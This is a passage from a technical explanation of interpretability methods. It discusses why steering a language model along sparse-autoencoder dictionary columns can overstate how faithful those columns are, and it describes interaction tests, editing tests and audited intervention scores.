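Suppose someone steers a model by adding α times an atom's column d. Let g be the gradient of some output score, such as the log-odds of the next word being "Japan". For small α, the score changes by about

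α (g · d)

Any direction that isn't perpendicular to g therefore has some effect. A large and specific effect shows that the direction causally influences the output, which a correlation between an atom and a topic can't show. But many different directions have nearly the same dot product with g.

A soft-frozen column makes the point well. Let d be 0.8r + 0.6a, where r is random and a is a direction the model really uses. In a space with thousands of dimensions, r is almost perpendicular to g, so nearly all of the effect comes from a. Adding 1.7 times as much of d has about the same effect on the score as adding a itself. Someone who judged the column by steering alone could easily take it for the real feature, although its cosine with the feature is only 0.6. (The random part is not free, since at high strengths it may disturb other outputs.)

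Merged atoms such as "blue square" also pass the test, because adding one adds both of its parts, a and b. One can look for an interaction by pushing along each direction alone and then along both:

f(x + a + b) − f(x + a) − f(x + b) + f(x)

Here f is the output score. If the result is close to zero over many inputs, the two effects simply add up, and nothing about the output requires a combined unit. If it is large, some later step combines the two directions, but that step may still receive them separately. (A score with a ceiling, such as a probability, can also produce a non-zero result by itself.)

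Researchers also often steer with weights far above any that occur on real text, so the model's response may come from a state it never normally reaches. The editing test partly avoids this problem by swapping in weights from another real input. But it requires learning which atoms to swap, and usually needs a group of them, so success shows that the group separates a city's country from its language, not that any one atom in it stands for the country.

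Other scores based on interventions are harder to trust. Chanin audited two that remove atoms and measure the effect on classifiers trained on the activations. One is meant to measure how well this removes a spurious correlation, such as that between profession and gender, and the other how well it damages the classifier for one class while sparing the rest. When 500 atoms were removed, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, so by these scores an untrained SAE would be better than a trained one.

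Testing the parts of a column is more informative than steering with the whole column. The earlier test on the "short" atom did this and gave evidence against treating the whole atom as the unit. But the researchers knew which part of the column to remove because they already had a classifier for first letters. For most atoms in a large dictionary, nobody has a hypothesis about what the parts are.
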